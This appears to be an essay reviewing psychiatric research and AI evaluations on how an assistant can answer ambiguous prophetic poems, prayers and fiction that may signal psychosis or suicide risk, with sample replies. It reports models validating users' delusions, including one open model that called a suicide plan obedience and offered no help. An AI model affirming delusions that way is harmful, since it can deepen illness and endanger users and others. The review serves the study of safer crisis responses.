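If an assistant adds a line about support to every reply, it doesn't have to guess who is ill. The line singles nobody out and reaches people who hide their distress too well for a classifier to flag. But people stop reading a notice they see every day, and the assistant learns nothing about the sender by showing it.

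An open question gives the assistant information, and it is worth asking even when the chance of a crisis is fairly low. A poet can answer it in a sentence, and it gives a frightened person a chance to talk about what is happening. The main objections are that writers shouldn't have to explain themselves, that someone with a plan can lie, and that the assistant still has to judge when a creative frame is unclear. These are good reasons to ask only once and not to treat the answer as proof.

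| Policy | A: draft poem | B: words from prayer | C: no sleep, Friday, the water | D: no comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, unless danger is explicit | Right | Right | Right only if a plan counts as explicit without any mention of death | May treat a frightened person as a poet |
| Always add a line about support | Unnecessary | May imply that prayer is a symptom | Far too little | Harmless, but the assistant learns nothing |
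| Ask one open question if the frame is unclear | Right, with no question needed | Right, with no question needed | Too little, because safety has to come first | Right |

### How psychiatrists ask about delusions

For *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (2014), Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues recorded 14 first meetings between psychiatrists and newly admitted patients in a hospital in Rome. They found 296 exchanges about delusions and sorted them by what the psychiatrist was trying to do.

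In 127 exchanges, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed and what had led them to believe it. In 52, the psychiatrist asked about the effects of the belief, such as how the patient felt, what they had done and why they were in hospital. In the other 117, the psychiatrist questioned the belief by challenging it or suggesting another explanation. By these counts, questioning the belief was more than twice as common as asking about its effects, although the paper's summary describes it as less common.

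Asking patients what they believed and how it affected them caused no arguments, but questioning the belief sometimes made them defensive. A psychiatrist asked one patient, who believed they brought bad luck, whether there was the slightest chance they were exaggerating, and the patient replied, "I am not wrong at all."

Patients also revealed danger when asked practical questions. One who believed that worms were eating their body mentioned putting hydrochloric acid on their skin to kill the worms. Another described a satellite that sent signals to hurt someone, but agreed that the belief faded when they felt relaxed. Asking about feelings showed that the belief was somewhat flexible, without a debate over whether the satellite existed.

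The researchers didn't follow up with the patients, so the study can't show which approach helped them. None of the 14 patients had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, so the study provides limited evidence about mania.

Avoiding the subject can backfire too. Zangrilli and colleagues describe an earlier study of outpatients in which psychiatrists avoided discussing delusions, but patients brought them up again as the appointment was ending, which led to open disagreement. An assistant that changes the subject whenever someone mentions a vision might cause a similar argument.

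### Sympathy without agreement

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, consider a patient with schizophrenia who writes that aliens have chosen him for an important mission. A clinician could acknowledge how much this matters to him, test the belief against reality, steer the conversation elsewhere or play along. Playing along is generally harmful because it can strengthen the belief. Any of the other three may be right, depending on the patient, and clinicians choose between them partly from evidence that doesn't appear in text, such as facial expression.

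Non-collusive empathy means acknowledging what a person feels without agreeing with a false belief. It suits an assistant because it requires little of that missing evidence. *Lost in Delusion* takes the idea from clinical writing by Lakeman and others, and gives a good example from GPT-5.5. A simulated 22-year-old barista has been self-harming and refuses to call a crisis line because she wants the chatbot to understand her, not other people to fix her. The model says it can understand why the pain feels useful without agreeing that she should keep hurting herself. It then suggests telling the crisis line that she doesn't want advice, just someone to stay with her.

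Claude Haiku 4.5 handled another simulated user, a cybersecurity consultant, much more coldly. He had said he was sleeping badly and that the model seemed to be more than a pattern-matcher. Haiku called his reliance on it a warning sign, and he took its bluntness as proof that it cared and was becoming conscious. A firm reply can therefore still feed a delusion.

Warmth is riskier still in weaker models. When the four open models in the study comforted deluded users, 73% to 81% of those replies also endorsed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% for users who were distressed but not deluded. An assistant should therefore make clear what it is sympathising with. For example, it can say "That sounds frightening", which responds to the person's fear, rather than "what a profound calling", which accepts the prophecy.

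Plain wording also matters. Garcia and colleagues point out that "Do everyone a favour, please" is normally a request for help, but a paranoid reader could take it as an instruction to die. An assistant that suspects illness should avoid irony and metaphor, even if they would suit the poem.

### Asking about faith

Clinicians have short sets of questions for taking a spiritual history, which means asking what part religion plays in a patient's life. FICA, one of the most widely used, covers the person's faith, its importance or influence, their religious community, and how they would like the clinician to address these matters in their care. HOPE covers sources of hope, organised religion, personal spirituality and the effects on medical care. Clinicians aren't supposed to use these questions to argue for or against a religion.

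In a randomised trial in Geneva with 84 outpatients who had schizophrenia or similar disorders, taking a spiritual history appeared clinically useful for about two-thirds of the patients. Three months later, the patients who were asked about their faith had attended more of their appointments than the others, but they were no more satisfied with their care and no more likely to take their medication. This suggests that many people with psychosis find the questions acceptable, but it isn't evidence that the questions can identify who has psychosis.

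An assistant needn't go through all of FICA. Asking whether someone has shared a vision with people at their church covers the community part and shows whether anyone else knows. If the person says they have told nobody because nobody else is worthy to hear it, that is more worrying than the vision itself.

### Asking about suicide

There is little evidence that asking someone about suicide plants the idea. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who weren't. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress, but the reviewers want more good trials before drawing a firm conclusion. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, reports that another meta-analysis, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about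 suicide*, found no harm and possibly some benefit.

There is less evidence about people with bipolar disorder. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a study in which 17 of 20 patients with the disorder said talking about suicide didn't distress them.

Repeated questions may be harder on people. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, people answered short surveys about suicidal thoughts repeatedly during their daily lives, and some reported ill effects. The study may exaggerate the problem, because its follow-up covered only bad effects, and only a week or two after the surveys ended. Still, the finding is a reason for an assistant not to ask about suicidal thoughts every time someone shares an elegy.

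Waiting for people to mention suicidal thoughts themselves is a poor alternative to asking directly. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested how well a language model could judge from people's writing how much support they needed. The model tended to miss suicidal thoughts until the researchers added an explicit question about them. Some of the improvement may be artificial, because the therapists who supplied the correct answers had rated each person's suicidality immediately beforehand.

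The wording of the question can affect the answer. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (2017), McCabe, Sterno and colleagues found 83 questions about suicidal thoughts in recordings of British psychiatric appointments. Most of the patients had schizophrenia. Three-quarters of the questions, such as "No thoughts of harming yourself?", invited a "no".

| How the psychiatrist phrased it | Questions | Answered no | Answered yes | Answered with a story |
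|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inviting "no" | 62 | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| Inviting "yes" | 21 | 43% | 38% | 19% |

Some of the gap may be because psychiatrists phrased the question differently when they sensed danger, but patients with more suicidal thoughts were not significantly more likely to get a question worded to invite a "yes". Even the word "any" makes it easier to answer "no", so "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is better than "You're not having any dark thoughts, are you?"

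Nearly a quarter of the patients answered with a story, usually because they had mixed feelings. The psychiatrists tended to press them for a yes or no. A poet might well answer with another image, and an assistant should treat that as an unfinished answer, not a "no". It can respond to what the person said and then repeat the plain question once.

### A graded procedure

These findings support a procedure in which the assistant does more only as the evidence becomes more worrying. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have stronger support than others.

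| Step | What the assistant does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the frame | Looks for a title, a request for edits, a named tradition or a statement that the text is fact | Judgement |
| 2. Look for cues outside the text | Checks what the sender says about their own life | Some evidence from patients and case reports, none on false alarms among mystical writers |
| 3. Answer the request | Helps with the text, unless someone may be in danger | Judgement |
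| 4. Ask one open question | Asks about the writer if the frame is unclear or there is a mild cue | Indirect evidence from hospital interviews; asking only once is judgement |
| 5. Ask about safety | Asks plainly about suicide or harm to others and urges immediate human help if danger is stated | Good evidence that asking about suicide is safe, less on wording; judgement on harm to others |
| 6. Lower the concern | Returns to the writing when the answers fit | Judgement |

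Six cues deserve particular attention in step 2: several nights without sleep, an event with a real date, a command to act, danger to a real person, stopped medication, and fear. Lost sleep and stopped medication appear repeatedly in the cases of AI-associated psychosis. All six are also common in fiction, so they count only when they seem to be about the sender's life. One mild cue is enough reason to ask a question, and a command to hurt someone is enough by itself to justify step 5.

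In step 4, the assistant should ask about the writer rather than the symbols, for example by asking what was going on when they wrote the lines. "What happens when the seventh lamp goes out?" is a good question in a poetry workshop, but someone who believes in the lamps may answer with more prophecy, which the assistant would then have to accept or dispute. This recommendation is a judgement call, because the psychiatrists in Rome asked about content without causing arguments.

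Reese and colleagues would be stricter. They penalise replies that challenge a delusion, and also those that give "any actionable advice or suggestions", because nobody has shown that language models can safely advise people with psychosis. That limit is sensible for medication, where the assistant should send the person back to whoever prescribed it. It is too strict in an emergency, because it would also penalise advice such as "stay away from the water".

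An explanation can make a sensitive question less jarring. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* reports that most patients liked a psychiatrist to begin a first consultation by saying what it would involve. An assistant can briefly say why it is asking: "I'm asking because you said you hadn't slept."

The assistant should be less concerned if the sender has an ordinary explanation for the text, is getting sleep, can talk about something else, or says the date is part of the plot. It should then stop asking and return to the poem. Any note it keeps for later conversations should include the sender's explanation.

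"I'm fine" is less reassuring, particularly after someone has described a plan, because people can hide their beliefs, as the Danish man did to leave hospital. If the sender of version C replied that it was all a thriller, the assistant could ask whether they had really been awake since Tuesday and whether the woman was real. A coherent answer should be enough for the assistant to resume work on the thriller, but if the sender really hadn't been sleeping, that would still be worth discussing.

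### Replies to the four versions

In version A, the sender is drafting a chapbook and asks whether line three works. A good reply is about line three:

> Yes, I'd keep it. After the fire and the lamps, "Sister, open the door" is the first thing a person might say aloud, and it brings someone else into the poem. I'd look at line two instead, because "seven" and "ninth" distract from each other. Do you want the reader to know who the sister is?

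The message ends with a question about craft. A diagnosing reply would be: "Line three is effective, but believing that fire speaks through you can be a sign of psychosis." That mistakes the poem's speaker for the poet. An affirming reply would be: "It works because it's true. The fire has chosen you." That tells the poet they have a religious calling, when they asked for an opinion on a line.

In version B, the words came to a churchgoer in prayer, and she asks which passages of scripture they echo:

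> The lamps and the door remind me most of Matthew 25, where the bridesmaids' lamps are going out and they ask to be let in. Song of Songs 5:2 has "Open to me, my sister". Revelation 4:5 has seven lamps of fire, and Isaiah 43 mentions water, fire and being called by name. I can't think of a passage about a ninth night. If you pray with other people, they may recognize passages I've missed.

This answers her question without deciding where the words came from. The last sentence draws on the community part of FICA but doesn't require her to explain herself. Replying "Hearing words in prayer may be an auditory hallucination, so please see a doctor" would insult her on almost no evidence. If the assistant said "God is warning you about the ninth night, and you must tell your church," it would be inventing a prophecy and giving her a mission, because she never said the lines were a warning.

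Version C, with its lost sleep and its plan to have a woman in the water on Friday, needs a different kind of reply:

> I'm worried that you or she could die. Are you thinking about killing yourself, or about taking her into the water even if it could kill her? Please stay away from the water, and don't take her there. Call emergency services now, on 911 in the US, 999 in the UK or 112 in the EU. Tell them that you haven't slept since Tuesday and what you plan to do on Friday. If she is with you, let her leave, and ask her to call too. Who could stay with you until help arrives?

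The assistant doesn't discuss the lamps or whether the water can sing. It names death because the sender hasn't, and it words its question so as not to invite a "no". Anthropic tells some Claude models to avoid "safety assessment questions" in a suspected crisis, but here the assistant needs to ask because a second person may be in danger. It doesn't wait for an answer before urging the sender to call, since the sender may never reply. It gives both people an instruction, because keeping only the sender company would do little for the woman. Whether the company should contact the police itself is a separate decision that needs stronger evidence.

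A diagnosing reply would be: "You are having a manic episode with psychotic features, and none of this is real." That might be correct, but it gives the sender something to argue about and doesn't address what might happen on Friday. An affirming reply would be: "This is a sacred calling, and Friday will show you both why." OLMo came close to this kind of reply in *Lost in Delusion*, where a simulated school principal named a bridge, said that going there was "not suicide", and called it obedience. The model described the plan as a choice rooted in faith and offered no help.

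In version D, the four lines arrive with no comment:

> I notice "Sister, open the door" most, because it's so plain after the fire and the lamps. The water in the last line surprised me, and I'm not sure yet how it connects. How did you come to write this? I'm happy to go through it line by line if it's a draft, but if it's about something that's happening to you, you can tell me about that instead.

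The comments are about the wording, so they don't endorse the prophecy. A poet could answer the question without guessing that the assistant was concerned, and a frightened person could answer it honestly. A helpline number would be premature, since the only cue is that the message doesn't say it is creative writing.

"This looks like disorganised thinking, and you may be psychotic" would be wrong even about the text, because its sentences are coherent. It is more tempting to affirm the message with a reply like "I hear the water too. The eighth lamp is already dark", but nobody asked the assistant to continue the poem. A poet might enjoy that reply, but a sender who believes the lines would take it as a new revelation.

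### A believer who means it literally

Suppose the sender of version D answers that God really did say the lamps will go out on the ninth night. She sleeps well, goes to work, has told her prayer group and is making no special preparations. She may be entirely well, and the assistant can help her study the passage without asking about her health again.

If she asks whether the assistant believes her, it should answer honestly: "I can't tell you whether God spoke to you. I have no evidence that anything will happen on the ninth night, but I'm glad to look at the text with you." If she rejects that answer, the assistant needn't keep trying to change her mind, and should return to the subject only if the belief starts to require something risky, such as giving up insulin or leaving a child alone.

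In one study of people with bipolar disorder, most of those who had recovered from mania regarded their religious experiences as both genuine and connected to the disorder. An assistant can encourage someone who sees their experiences this way to sleep and call their doctor without asking them to give up the religious meaning.

### A writer who discloses through fiction

Some people find it easier to give their own thoughts to a character. If a user sends a story about a woman who gives away her books and says goodbye to each neighbour, the assistant can comment on the scene and then ask, "Is any of this close to your own life?" Most novelists will find this easy to answer, and users who were writing about themselves can start talking about it directly without having to admit that the story was a pretence.

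The assistant should be more direct with the writer of the chrysalis message, because he had been depressed. A good reply would be, "A chrysalis can mean a change, but I'm worried that you may be talking about dying. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If he answers with another metaphor, the assistant should repeat the question and give him a way to reach someone immediately. It should also leave out any detail that could help him carry out a plan, even if he says it's for a story.

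This will sometimes interrupt a novelist who is well. Studies of asking people about suicide suggest that the interruption is unlikely to do lasting harm, although the questions in those studies came from researchers and clinicians, not from an assistant helping someone write a chapter.

### A collaboration that stops being fiction

The hardest case is a story that the writer gradually comes to believe, as happened to the user who developed a new mysticism out of stories about cosmology. An assistant that has spent weeks helping to write a prophecy is badly placed to question it. *Lost in Delusion* calls this "narrative debt".

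Rereading the conversation isn't enough to fix this. When the open models had to summarise it before each reply, they offered help less often, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. It was more effective to judge whether the user held a delusional belief and then work out how to respond. In a creative collaboration, the equivalent is to check now and then whether the user still treats the text as fiction.

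If the answer is no, the assistant should drop the prophetic voice and describe the change:

> I'm going to stop writing in the prophet's voice for now. The ninth night used to be a chapter in your novel, but today you asked whether to quit your job before it comes. I wrote many of those lines as fiction, and I don't know of anything that makes them true. What has changed for you, and how have you been sleeping?

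This reply recounts a little of the conversation, which Anthropic discourages, but it lets the user explain in one sentence if the job question was for a character. It also takes responsibility for the lines the assistant wrote, which the user might otherwise remember as independent confirmation.

The assistant should pause the prophecy until the answer is clear, but it can still help the user with a letter to an employer, suggest waiting before resigning, or help them tell a friend what has been happening. A sudden change of tone may hurt someone who has relied on the prophet's voice for weeks, and they might take it as part of the prophecy. A writer and an assistant could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start on a phrase that means "outside the story". Nobody has tested this, but it would take a novelist very little effort.
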